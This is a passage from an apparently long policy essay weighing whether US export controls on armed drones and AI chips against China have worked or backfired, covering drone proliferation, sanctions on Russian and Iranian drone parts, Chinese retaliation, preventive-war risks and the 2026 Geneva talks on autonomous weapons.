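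American policy denied the United Arab Emirates the drone it preferred, the Reaper, but not the ability to carry out drone strikes. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) records that the country acquired armed Chinese drones in the mid-2010s and used them in Yemen and Libya. Washington approved a sale of armed Reapers in 2020, but the Biden administration paused it. By September 2022, Turkey had reportedly delivered 20 of its Bayraktar TB2 drones to the Emirates, which still wants Reapers.

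Turkey has since become the largest seller. According to CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), Turkey, China and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65% of them, China 26% and the United States 8%. Drone Wars UK counts 24 countries that got their first armed drones from Turkey after the start of 2021.

CNAS blames American adherence to the missile regime for the rise of these competitors. The timing fits, but other causes probably mattered as much. The United States relaxed its interpretation of the regime in 2020 and still sold few armed drones. Price is one likely reason. Croatia is paying about $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, or about $16 million each. Germany ordered eight American SeaGuardians for €1.9 billion, almost €240 million each. The SeaGuardian is a much more capable aircraft and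 the packages differ, but a buyer like Burkina Faso would probably not have bought one. China also places fewer conditions on how buyers use its drones. China and Turkey would therefore have found customers even if Washington had been willing to sell.

The regime also did little to restrain Turkey, a member since 1997. The TB2 carries about 150 kilograms, well below the Category I limit. The newer Akinci carries more than a tonne, and Drone Wars UK lists confirmed or reported deliveries of it to at least eight countries. A voluntary agreement depends on every capable supplier holding back, including allies that want to sell drones.

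### What the statistical studies found

Sales figures don't show whether a country without armed drones couldn't get them or didn't want them. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) built the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones to test whether interest or ability explained it better, and found that both mattered. Countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, and technological capacity strongly predicted whether a country would obtain the most sophisticated ones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drones than countries with mixed systems.

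Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann tracked the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019 in *Who's prone to drone?* (2022). They treated China's arrival as an exporter as a supply shock, a sudden change in what buyers could get. If a lack of sellers had been holding countries back, the new owners should mostly be countries that China would supply and the United States wouldn't. That is roughly what they found. Until 2010, a country's type of government had no significant effect. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones, and in a 2020 essay the three put the difference at more than eight to one. Countries seeking status were also more likely to pursue them.

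This is some of the best evidence that denial can work, because it suggests that some governments wanted armed drones but went without until someone would sell to them. It also shows how easily denial can fail, since one new exporter was enough to change the pattern. The restraint also unintentionally affected who got the weapons. American allies were left waiting, while nine of China's 11 customers were not democracies.

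The numbers are small, though, with only 18 new owners in the later period. China's entry also coincided with the Arab uprisings, and the rise of Islamic State soon followed, which may have increased demand among the same governments. The data stop just before Turkey's drone exports boomed. Turkey's customers include Poland, Romania and Croatia, so the advantage for non-democracies may have shrunk since.

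### Are advanced drones too hard to copy?

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli think that people who worry about the spread of modern weapons underestimate how hard they are to make and use. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they argued that a country needs more than the aircraft. It also needs an industry that can design the drone and make its parts work together, trained crews and analysts, secure communications and bases, and an organisation that can act on what the drone finds. They pointed out that even rich countries with strong armed forces, such as Germany and France, had struggled with advanced drones.

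Their 2019 article, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, applied this to advanced weapons in general. Before the First World War, Germany could match new British battleships fairly quickly. China has had much more trouble matching American stealth fighters, despite extensive spying. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter has millions of lines of software, and much of the knowledge needed to make it work comes from engineers' experience, not from files that a spy could steal.

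The record since then partly supports them. India worked on an armed drone of its own for more than a decade before ending the project in January 2024, and Indonesia cancelled one after at least seven years. Countries that bought drones had trouble too. By 2019 crashes and maintenance problems had left Iraq with only one working Chinese CH-4, according to an American military report cited by Drone Wars UK. Jordan was so unhappy with its six that it tried to sell them.

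However, buyers can hire people with some of the skills they lack. Drone Wars UK thinks Turkish contractors may have flown Azerbaijan's TB2s in the 2020 war with Armenia, because Azerbaijan used them in combat so soon after ordering them. Contractors probably also operate the drones at a base in eastern Libya.

Cheap drones are a bigger problem for the argument. IISS's *UAVs* (2026), a study by a London defence institute, reports that only around 10% of the companies now making drones in Ukraine worked in that or a related sector before 2022. The rest learned to make useful weapons within a few years. These drones are simpler than the systems Gilli and Gilli had in mind, and pilots of small attack drones complain of low hit rates, weak warheads and trouble with bad weather. Cheap parts have made simple drones much easier to build, but running a large drone force is still difficult. IISS attributes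 the scale of drone use in the war partly to both governments' ability to organise buying, production and deployment.

A large autonomous swarm would combine cheap aircraft with complicated software and demanding organisation, so Gilli and Gilli's argument may still apply to it. If so, this supports the case for denial only to a limited extent, because a rival that can't copy a weapon even with the plans is already at a disadvantage, and an export ban adds little. Controls are most useful for goods that a rival can't make but could easily use if somebody sold them, which describes data-centre chips much better than drones.

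### Foreign parts in Russian and Iranian drones

Sanctions on Russia and Iran are a stricter test because they restrict parts as well as finished weapons. In January 2023 CNN reported that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, 40 of the 52 parts removed from a captured Shahed-136 appeared to come from 13 American companies. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, found a similar share, 82%, in Iranian drones it examined in 2022. The same year RUSI counted at least 450 kinds of foreign-made parts in 27 Russian military systems, including drones.

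These counts record who made a part, not who sold it to Iran or Russia. Many of the parts were ordinary commercial electronics that dealers resell worldwide, so a manufacturer may not have known where they ended up. The counts show that sanctions failed to keep the parts out, but not how many more Russia and Iran would have obtained without sanctions.

IISS doubts that either side in Ukraine could keep mass-producing drones without affordable off-the-shelf electronics, motors and batteries. Russia responded to sanctions by buying through intermediaries and making more parts itself. Ukraine did the same when China limited direct exports of some drone parts.

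The antennas that protect Russia's Shaheds from jamming show how substitution works. Each antenna has several elements, which let the drone locate the source of an interfering signal and filter it out. The first Shaheds in Ukraine had Iranian antennas with four elements. Russia replaced these with its own four-element model, and some drones now have Chinese antennas with 16. The replacements got better under sanctions because China, a large industrial country, was willing to supply them.

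Something similar happened when Canada stopped exporting the TB2's camera system to Turkey after the 2020 war. Turkey switched to a Turkish-made one, and most of the 24 countries that got their first armed drones from Turkey received them after that.

Figures on cost and output also suggest that sanctions hindered production without stopping it. In August 2025 CNN reported a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that a Shahed-type drone cost Russia about $200,000 in 2022 and about $70,000 in 2025. The earlier figure was the average Russia paid while it depended on Iran, so the fall mostly reflects the move to mass production in Russia. Leaked documents that the Washington Post published in 2023 described a plan to build 6,000 of the drones by the summer of 2025, and Russia launched about 5,300 in October 2025 alone.

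Sanctions did raise the price of parts. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for buyers elsewhere. Russia therefore paid about 70% more than it would have if its prices had followed everyone else's. For a drone with parts that would otherwise cost $10,000, that adds $7,000, or a tenth of the $70,000 total. This extra cost is worth imposing on an enemy during a war, but a government that badly wants the drones will pay it.

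### Armed groups

Controls aimed at a rival state do very little to stop other users. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, writing in Lawfare, count 91 non-state groups that had launched a drone attack by 2023. A group counts even if it attacked only once with a crude device, so the total is a better measure of how widely drones have spread than of how dangerous each group is. The number of states using drones rose from 16 in 2018 to 40 in 2023.

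Some groups start with commercial drones, and others build their own. The Cipher Brief reports that Islamic State adopted small commercial drones for reconnaissance and later dropped grenades from them in Iraq. Russia's defence ministry said that 13 improvised drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018. Restrictions on selling Reapers could not have prevented that attack, because the drones had simple wooden airframes, small petrol engines and satellite navigation.

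Other groups get drones from a state. CNAS lists Hezbollah, the Houthis and Palestinian Islamic Jihad among the recipients of Iranian attack drones. Refusing to sell a drone also doesn't protect its design once it is used near an enemy. Iran brought down a secret American RQ-170 in 2011 and now flies drones modelled on it, according to the New Lines Institute.

Some arguments for denial rest on a general fear of AI weapons spreading. Controls on China's access to data-centre chips don't address that fear, because an armed group needs only a cheap processor and free software to give its drones target recognition. Supporters of the controls can fairly reply that they are trying to slow China's military and never promised to disarm militias. A group with a dozen drones is also much less dangerous than a state with a hundred thousand.

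### What Washington conceded in August 2026

The United States has now partly accepted that it can't control the supply of small drones. On 13 August 2026 BIS replaced the flight-time limits of 30 minutes and one hour that had applied earlier in the year. According to the law firm Steptoe, exporters can now send civil drones that fly for less than three hours and less than 300 kilometres to most destinations without a licence. The rule also removes the licence requirement for related software and technology in most cases.

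The reason was that buyers could get similar drones from other countries. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) had already acknowledged that features that "once provided a military advantage" were increasingly available to consumers at much lower prices. According to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026), the administration's view in August was that the old requirements hurt American companies and did little for security. Those requirements may not have been stopping much trade, since BIS expected its January changes to reduce licence applications by only 30 a year.

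The concession is limited. Exporters still need a licence to sell these drones to China's military. BIS also kept stricter controls on any drone that contains certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation sensors, so that an adversary can't buy a cheap drone to get these parts. It was sensible to remove most of the control on an aircraft that anyone can buy and keep it on the parts that are harder to find elsewhere.

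Foreign availability is also a convenient argument for a government that wants to sell more drones. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) reports that on the same day, President Trump imposed tariffs of up to 100% on imported drones to encourage production at home. Whatever the government's motives, Chinese companies do dominate the market, which supports BIS's argument.

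### Chips have far fewer makers

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Drone Export Controls to Bolster Defense Industrial Base* links the January drone rule to the decision that month to consider licences for AI chips to China. The law firm infers that the administration has realised overly strict controls can harm American industry, especially when foreign alternatives are common. That reasoning fits small drones much better than the H200 chip. A buyer who can't get an American quadcopter can get a Chinese one the same week, but Chinese companies have no other source of chips equivalent to the H200 in large numbers.

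| Item | Who can supply it | What a refused buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Large armed drones | The United States, Israel, China, Turkey, Iran and others | Buy from another country |
| Small drones and their parts | Hundreds of companies, many of them Chinese | Buy from another company |
| The best data-centre chips | A few mostly American designers, using Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines | Smuggle, rent, or make do with fewer and slower Chinese chips |

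The missile regime's record suggests that export controls work better when few countries make the weapon. Ford, who criticised the regime's effect on drones, thought it had worked quite well for missiles and that most of the worst sales came from non-members such as North Korea. Long-range ballistic missiles are hard to make, and few countries will sell them.

Chip controls also have a different target from the missile regime, which mostly kept drones from third countries. China was never a member of the regime and was free to supply those countries. Because chip controls are aimed at China itself, no comparable outside supplier is ready to replace the United States. China could still supply other countries with chips, as it did with drones, if Huawei eventually makes more than Chinese customers need, but at present it can't meet demand at home.

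The early lead in armed drones still lasted about a decade. The United States carried out its first drone strike in 2001, and only two other countries had armed drones before 2011. Refusals to sell explain only part of this, because few other countries knew how to make armed drones then. But a decade is much longer than the few years that Amodei hopes chip controls will gain.

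## Can withholding AI backfire?

Gaining a few years would not be worth it if withholding AI also made China stronger, weakened American industry or made war more likely. Critics of the controls describe five ways this could happen. The evidence is strongest for retaliation, because China has openly retaliated against American restrictions and the United States has changed its policy partly as a result. Lost sales are also easy to document, but the harm critics say they do to American research is not easy to show. Controls have probably sped up China's effort to make its own chips, though that effort began long before the controls. There is little sign so far that withholding AI makes governments rush weapons into service or stop talking to each other. The evidence is weakest for the worst outcome, in which a country that expects to fall behind sabotages the leader or starts a war.

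### Retaliation

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, and makes most drone parts. It can withhold materials and parts that American factories need, much as Washington withholds chips. Triolo says Beijing is building a "mirror image" of American export controls, with checks on how buyers use the goods and rules that apply to companies abroad.

Beijing nearly always gives national security as its reason, so outsiders usually have to infer a link to American policy from the timing.

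| Date | What China did | Reason Beijing gave | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips | National security | Washington was preparing more limits on chips |
| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | National security | New American chip controls, a day earlier |
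| April 2025 | Required licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | National security and non-proliferation | New American tariffs, two days earlier |
| October 2025 | Widened the rare-earth controls | National security | An American rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, ten days earlier |
| August 2026 | Began strict review of drone-related exports to the United States | National security, and retaliation | American limits on Chinese drones and other goods |
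| November 2026 | Revised its drone controls for all countries | National security and non-proliferation | Nothing specific |

The link to export controls is closest in December 2024 and October 2025. In 2023 a foreign ministry spokesman said the metal controls targeted no specific country, but they were widely seen as a response to American pressure on China's technology industry, according to TMTPost's *China Announces Export Control on Drone*.

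Triolo treats the April 2025 licences as a response to the chip controls too, but they were more likely a response to the tariffs. His claim that Beijing had been preparing its licensing system since 2022 is more convincing. China may have built that system because of the chip controls and then used it because of the tariffs.

Retaliation can also hurt allies. The American rule of September 2025 threatened Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips whose Chinese owner was on the Entity List. The Dutch government took control of the company the next day. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packages there, and carmakers in several countries ran short of chips. In November the United States suspended its rule, and China suspended the controls it had announced in October.

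Bresnick, who wants tighter controls, writes that China's rare-earth restrictions "spooked" Washington into a détente over technology. This is the best evidence that denial can backfire, because American restrictions provoked a response that helped loosen the chip controls. Nvidia's lobbying and the prospect of more sales probably helped too.

Retaliation could also weaken American defences against drones. Interceptor missiles need rare-earth magnets, and Triolo doubts that China will ever license these for military use in the United States. He expects replacing even some of China's supply to take many years and eventually hundreds of billions of dollars. Patriot stocks would already take about two years to recover from the Iran war, and a shortage of magnets could delay that further.

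Supporters of denial can reply that China would be able to restrict rare earth exports even without the chip controls. It withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010 after a collision involving a fishing boat, and the chip controls came 12 years later. Dropping the controls now would leave the United States just as dependent on Chinese magnets and would teach Beijing that the threat works. This is a good argument for finding other suppliers, but until they exist, each new control still risks an expensive response.

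### China's drone-export controls in 2026

The chip controls don't seem to have caused China's newest export restrictions, which cover drones. On 5 August 2026 China began case-by-case reviews of all exports to the United States of drones, components and related technology on its dual-use list. Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026) gives national security and non-proliferation as the official reasons.

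On the same day, however, China's commerce ministry called the controls a countermeasure. Its main complaint was that the US Federal Communications Commission had stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones in December 2025 and had since restricted other equipment. It also objected that Washington had added Chinese companies to a forced-labour blacklist one day after a call between the two countries' trade negotiators. Associated Press' *China announces countermeasures against Washington, including controls on drone exports* (2026) puts the number of companies at 43.

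The ministry's statement doesn't mention AI chips, though Chinese officials may have had them in mind. The August controls are evidence that China retaliates against trade restrictions in general, but weak evidence about what happens when Washington withholds AI.

The controls are also narrower than they sound. According to chinatechbite, the list covers engines above 16 kilowatts and certain thermal imagers, targeting lasers and motion sensors, but not most of DJI's camera drones. The restrictions on technology may matter more in the long run, because an American company can change suppliers faster than it can learn to run a production line.

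McNabb (2026), in *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains*, expected the controls to slow deliveries for American drone makers rather than cause immediate shortages. These companies were already short of parts, mostly for a reason other than the controls. In March 2026, eleven companies won Pentagon orders for a total of 22,320 first-person-view attack drones, due within four and a half months. By 25 August they had delivered 13,440, or 60%, according to Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Three companies had filled their orders, and the other eight had together delivered about 45% of theirs.

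Roblin says the drones were delayed because American law forbids Chinese parts in them and other suppliers don't make enough motors, batteries, sensors and chips. China's August controls had been in force for only 20 days, so they can't account for much of the delay. But the shortage gives some idea of what a complete Chinese cut-off would do to American companies that still buy Chinese parts.

The November rules apply to every destination, and they loosened some controls while tightening others. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reports that full licensing now starts at three hours of flight, up from one. Drones that fly for between 30 minutes and three hours and can cope with strong gusts need only a certificate, which exporters get by filing information before each shipment. Autopilots designed for drones now need a licence. The United States had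 already adopted the same three-hour limit in August, so the two governments now use roughly the same threshold to separate ordinary drones from sensitive ones.

Russia may lose more from these rules than the United States does. They cover some of the engines in the Shaheds that Russia assembles in Tatarstan, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). Ukraine's sanctions commissioner thanked China but said some critical parts were still exempt. China had also tightened its drone controls in 2024, when Western governments were criticising its stance on the war in Ukraine (Fortune, 2024). Diplomatic pressure over the war is therefore a plausible motive for the November rules, though Beijing mentions only security, non-proliferation and the misuse of drones.

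The American rule on rented computing, announced on 16 November, is a better test of whether withholding AI provokes retaliation. On 17 November, China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

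A week later, though, Beijing made a small concession. In 2024 it had banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It later suspended the ban for a year, and that suspension was about to end. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. China kept a separate ban on selling dual-use goods to American military users.

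Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of preventing further controls and doesn't want to antagonise him. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), which quotes her, adds that the trade truce needs renewing by 10 January. An extension of only two months lets China see what happens to the truce before deciding whether to retaliate. Judging from these dates, Beijing may have postponed retaliation rather than ruled it out.

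### Lost sales and lost leverage

Export controls prevent American companies from selling to some customers. The industry argues that chip companies pay for research out of sales, so a smaller market means less research and eventually worse products. If so, controls meant to preserve an American lead would slowly reduce it.

Export controls have cost American companies money. In April 2025 Washington required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. A 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which Triolo cites, found that controls had cut the total market value of affected American suppliers by about $130 billion. That figure reflects investors' expectations, so it is better evidence that investors were alarmed than that the companies suffered lasting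 harm.

Nvidia's research spending has so far gone up, from $7.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later. In the later year, its revenue from China was about $17 billion, or 13% of its total. If it had lost all of that and cut research in proportion, it would still have spent about $11.2 billion on research, roughly 50% more than before the controls. The real loss would probably have been smaller, because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply.

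Triolo's case is stronger for makers of chipmaking machines, because they depend more on Chinese buyers. He predicts that the controls will "cripple" them, and says Chinese toolmakers now compete with them in other countries. But Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, increased its research spending from $2.8 billion in 2022 to $3.2 billion in 2024. Its sales to China rose from about $7 billion to $10 billion, partly because Chinese chipmakers were stocking up on machines they could still buy. Those sales could fall once the factories are full or Chinese machines improve, so the harm may come later.

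Buyers of many other products can find another supplier. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), an opinion piece by Imran Khalid, cites a survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies. Among members waiting for export licences, 82% said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. These companies have an interest in saying so, and the survey covers much more than AI chips, which are harder to replace.

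Critics also argue that the United States has used up its leverage. Washington can threaten to cut off Chinese companies that depend on American chips in a crisis, for instance over Taiwan, but it has much less to threaten once it has cut them off. Bresnick replies that Beijing expects Washington to restrict chips at any time, and prepares for it even when sales are allowed.

Cutting off chip sales would also give the US little leverage during a short war, because a data centre with American chips keeps working for years after sales stop. Factories that make missiles or motors need a constant supply of new rare-earth magnets, which probably helps explain why China's threats over rare earths have been more effective than American threats over chips.

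The loss of information may be more serious. The 2022 rules made American companies withdraw staff from advanced Chinese chip factories, and Triolo says the industry now knows much less about what happens inside them. That information would help a government judge how long its controls will work.

### A protected market for Chinese chips

Chinese AI companies used to buy Nvidia's chips because the chips were better and already had good software. When these companies can't get enough of them, some buy from Huawei instead. Huawei can then spend the income on better designs, its manufacturers gain experience from larger orders, and programmers adapt their software to its chips. All of this makes Huawei's next chips more attractive, so export controls meant to hold China back could eventually create a Chinese competitor to Nvidia.

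Triolo thinks this has happened, and points to China's rapid switch to domestic suppliers and coordinated national investment since 2022. Bresnick also reports that Beijing has told data centres to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to get half of their machines domestically.

Bresnick concludes instead, from the same facts, that more American chips would help China's AI companies now but wouldn't persuade the government to stop paying for substitutes. For more than a decade Beijing has invested in Chinese chips while letting its companies use the best foreign ones. It protects its own market even when American chips are on offer. In June 2026 it still hadn't approved imports of the H200, although Washington had been willing to consider licences since January.

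Spending figures mostly support Bresnick. China's main national chip fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. If the third had also grown by 47%, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, so around 44 billion yuan ($6 billion) might be a response to the controls.

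Sales of chipmaking machines in China also rose quickly before the controls. According to the industry association SEMI, they grew from $13.5 billion in 2019 to $29.6 billion in 2021, dipped to $28.3 billion in 2022, and reached $49.6 billion in 2024. Some of the later increase was stockpiling, and much of the equipment makes chips simpler than those AI needs.

Neither series allows a clear comparison. The United States had already restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019, so the earlier growth may also be partly a reaction to American policy. The national fund's figures also exclude a lot of local and private money.

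Bresnick's argument is about government action and is weaker for private buyers. Before the controls, Beijing was already promoting domestic chips, but Chinese AI companies still preferred Nvidia's. The controls gave these companies a reason to spend time and money on Huawei's software, which government encouragement alone had not done. The controls have therefore probably brought forward the date when China can do without American chips, though nobody knows by how much.

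Whether chip controls backfire depends on when an advantage in AI would be most valuable. Suppose controls keep China short of chips until 2032, and that without them China would have bought chips freely but depended on foreign suppliers until 2035. Someone who expects the decisive years to come before 2032, as Amodei does, should accept that trade, but there is much less reason to accept it if one expects a long competition with no decisive moment.

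Withholding chips also looks less worthwhile if they matter less than they used to. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, because the technology has outgrown a hardware-centred policy. The small gap between the best Chinese and American models fits that argument, but running many AI agents still takes a lot of chips.

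### Haste and mistrust

A government that thinks it is losing a race may field weapons before it has tested them properly. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a truck endangers everyone nearby, and one that misidentifies a foreign ship could start a larger conflict.

The United States and China are both in a hurry, but it is hard to blame chip controls. The Pentagon gave its eleven drone makers two and a half months to deliver half of their orders, and the PLA's requests for AI often set short deadlines too. The war in Ukraine is enough to explain the Pentagon's deadlines, and the PLA may just want quick, cheap trials. Nobody seems to have shown that either military reduced its testing because of export controls.

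Withholding AI could also reduce haste if the leading country used the extra time to be more careful, as Amodei hopes. But a government could just as easily use its lead to move further ahead, and a lead does nothing to calm the country that is behind.

If controls leave China with weaker models, the PLA might use them anyway, and its commanders may get worse advice in a crisis. Bresnick warns that software for advising commanders, combined with AI-made fake images and recordings, could lead to miscalculation and unintended escalation. But a model good enough to avoid those mistakes would also be better at planning attacks, so the risk of bad advice is a weak reason to supply one.

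The evidence so far counts against the claim that withholding AI from a rival prevents talks. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel in September 2026, almost four years after the first chip controls, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its rule on rented computing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

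These results are modest. "Involved" could mean approving every strike or just switching the system on, and Bessent described no way for either side to check on the other. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, notes that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. The two governments might have agreed on more if they trusted each other more, but export controls haven't stopped them from talking about military AI.

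### Sabotage and preventive war

The argument about escalation starts from what a country expects to happen if it waits. Suppose its chance of winning a conflict is *p*₁ now and will fall to *p*₂ later, that winning is worth *V*, and that fighting costs *C*. If it could expect to get about *p*₂*V* by waiting and bargaining, then attacking now looks better when

(*p*₁ − *p*₂)*V* > *C*.

Let *V* be 100 and *C* be 30. If the country expects its chance to fall from 50% to 40%, attacking early gains it 10, which is less than the cost of 30. If it expects a fall from 50% to 10%, attacking early gains it 40, which is more than the cost. So a large and permanent disadvantage could be a reason to attack, but a small one isn't.

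The strongest argument for denial also suggests how denial could backfire. If Chinese leaders believed Amodei's comparison of swordsmen and Marines, they would have a strong reason to attack before the gap opened. If a lead in AI is worth much less than he suggests, they have little reason to attack, but the United States also gains less from withholding chips.

The usual historical example is Japan in 1941. It bought about 80% of its oil from the United States, and when Washington cut off the supply that summer, Japan had perhaps two years' worth in storage. It attacked Pearl Harbor in December. Denial can therefore contribute to a war, but Japan was already fighting in China and its fuel was running out. China can keep using the chips it has, and its factories make more every year, so its leaders have no similar deadline.

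A country could also attack the rival's AI directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence based on this threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI on its own, rivals sabotage its project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position because sabotage is relatively easy.

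The strategy combines deterrence through the threat of sabotage with two other policies: states should compete by using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and they should keep AI that could be used as a weapon away from "rogue actors". The second policy is a kind of denial, but it is aimed at groups such as terrorists, while the chip controls are aimed at China. Against a major rival, the strategy relies mainly on the threat of sabotage.

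Chip controls against China fit awkwardly into this scheme. A Chinese planner could easily see them, together with American efforts to build superintelligent AI, as the kind of bid for dominance that justifies sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors would presumably answer that the threat of sabotage should make both sides hold back before anyone carries it out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the same hope, that countries will police themselves and avoid provocative projects. It also describes how the threat could fail, with states escalating from cyberattacks and corrupting each other's models to destroying data centres or the supply of chips.

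Deterrence of this kind works only if each side knows how far the other has got and which projects the other would consider too dangerous. Nuclear tests and missile silos are fairly easy to detect, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Countries have sometimes, but not always, attacked a rival to stop it from developing a technology they feared. The United States and Israel have sabotaged and bombed Iran's nuclear programme. But when American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, before its first test, President Johnson decided against it. In both cases the stronger country was considering the attack, so they leave open what a strong country that was falling behind would do.

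Ending the controls wouldn't remove the danger either. Even if China and the United States had equally advanced AI, each could still fear that the other was about to make a breakthrough. Fear of falling behind comes from the belief that AI will be decisive, and the controls add to that fear mostly by making one side more likely to lose.

### Do chip controls make an attack on Taiwan more likely?

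Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Some people think this protects the island, because a war would cut China off from chips it needs. If so, export controls weaken that protection, since China has less to lose in a war if it already can't buy the best chips. But the controls cover only a small part of what Taiwan makes. China still buys large quantities of ordinary chips from Taiwan, and a war would also disrupt China's trade with much of the world.

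China would be unlikely to gain working factories by invading. The factories depend on Dutch machines, imported materials and support from foreign engineers. China would probably lose access to all three, and the equipment is easy to wreck.

More worryingly, China could improve its relative position by destroying Taiwan's chip factories or blockading the island. American companies produce far more AI computing power than Huawei, and nearly all of it relies on those factories. Without them, both countries would be short of new chips, and much of the American advantage in production would disappear. The effect would take time, because American companies would keep the chips already in their data centres. New factories in the United States also reduce China's incentive to attack or blockade Taiwan as they open.

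The timing of Chinese military pressure on Taiwan suggests that chip controls aren't the cause. China held huge exercises around the island in August 2022, two months before the first chip controls, after a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. It held more in May 2024, days after Taiwan inaugurated President Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing considers a separatist. It has responded to chip controls with threats, bans on metal exports and negotiations.

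The absence of a war since 2022 is much weaker evidence. Suppose the chance of an attack was 2% a year and the controls doubled it to 4%. Four peaceful years would have been 85% likely, compared with 92% without the controls, so the peace doesn't rule out even a doubling of the risk.

Controls could also make an attack less likely. If they slow the PLA's work on finding ships and planning strikes, Chinese leaders may be less confident that an invasion would succeed. Whether this outweighs the added incentive to act early is unknown, and may depend mostly on whether Beijing expects its position to improve or worsen. China is already closing some of the gap with its own chips, so waiting probably still looks better to its leaders than fighting.

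## Would agreements, defences or larger production work better?

Governments could also protect their countries from a rival's drones by agreeing to limit autonomous weapons, building better defences, or building more drones of their own. These alternatives make the risks of denial harder to justify. Governments could combine any of them with denial, though denial makes some of them easier and others harder.

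### The Geneva talks

The main forum for limiting autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty that already restricts landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to begin negotiating rules by the end of 2026.

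They missed that deadline at their review conference in November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

The wording grew weaker during the last night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a draft from about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November that still told states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and both were gone by 3:30 a.m. The final text leaves open whether the result will be binding. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and blames the United States as well as Russia for weakening earlier drafts.

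Most governments want binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour halfway through the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, gives the group's worldwide figure as 130, with only about a dozen countries opposed. But the opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel, which all make a lot of weapons.

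Løvold thinks the supporters should now seek a treaty elsewhere. They could follow the example of 1997, when governments banned anti-personnel mines without the United States, Russia or China. That treaty probably saved many lives, but it didn't bind the countries that stayed out. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would have the same weakness.

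The United States argues that the existing laws of war cover these weapons. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't mean that a person must approve each attack. China's position sounds stricter but would permit almost as much. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its 2022 proposal would ban only weapons that have all the features on a list, including that nobody can stop them once they start, so it would allow a swarm that chose its own targets but obeyed a recall order.

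Even a binding treaty might not cover the weapons that matter most in a war over Taiwan. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and any whose effects people can't adequately predict or control. A predictable swarm that attacked only ships and missile launchers could still be legal under such a ban.

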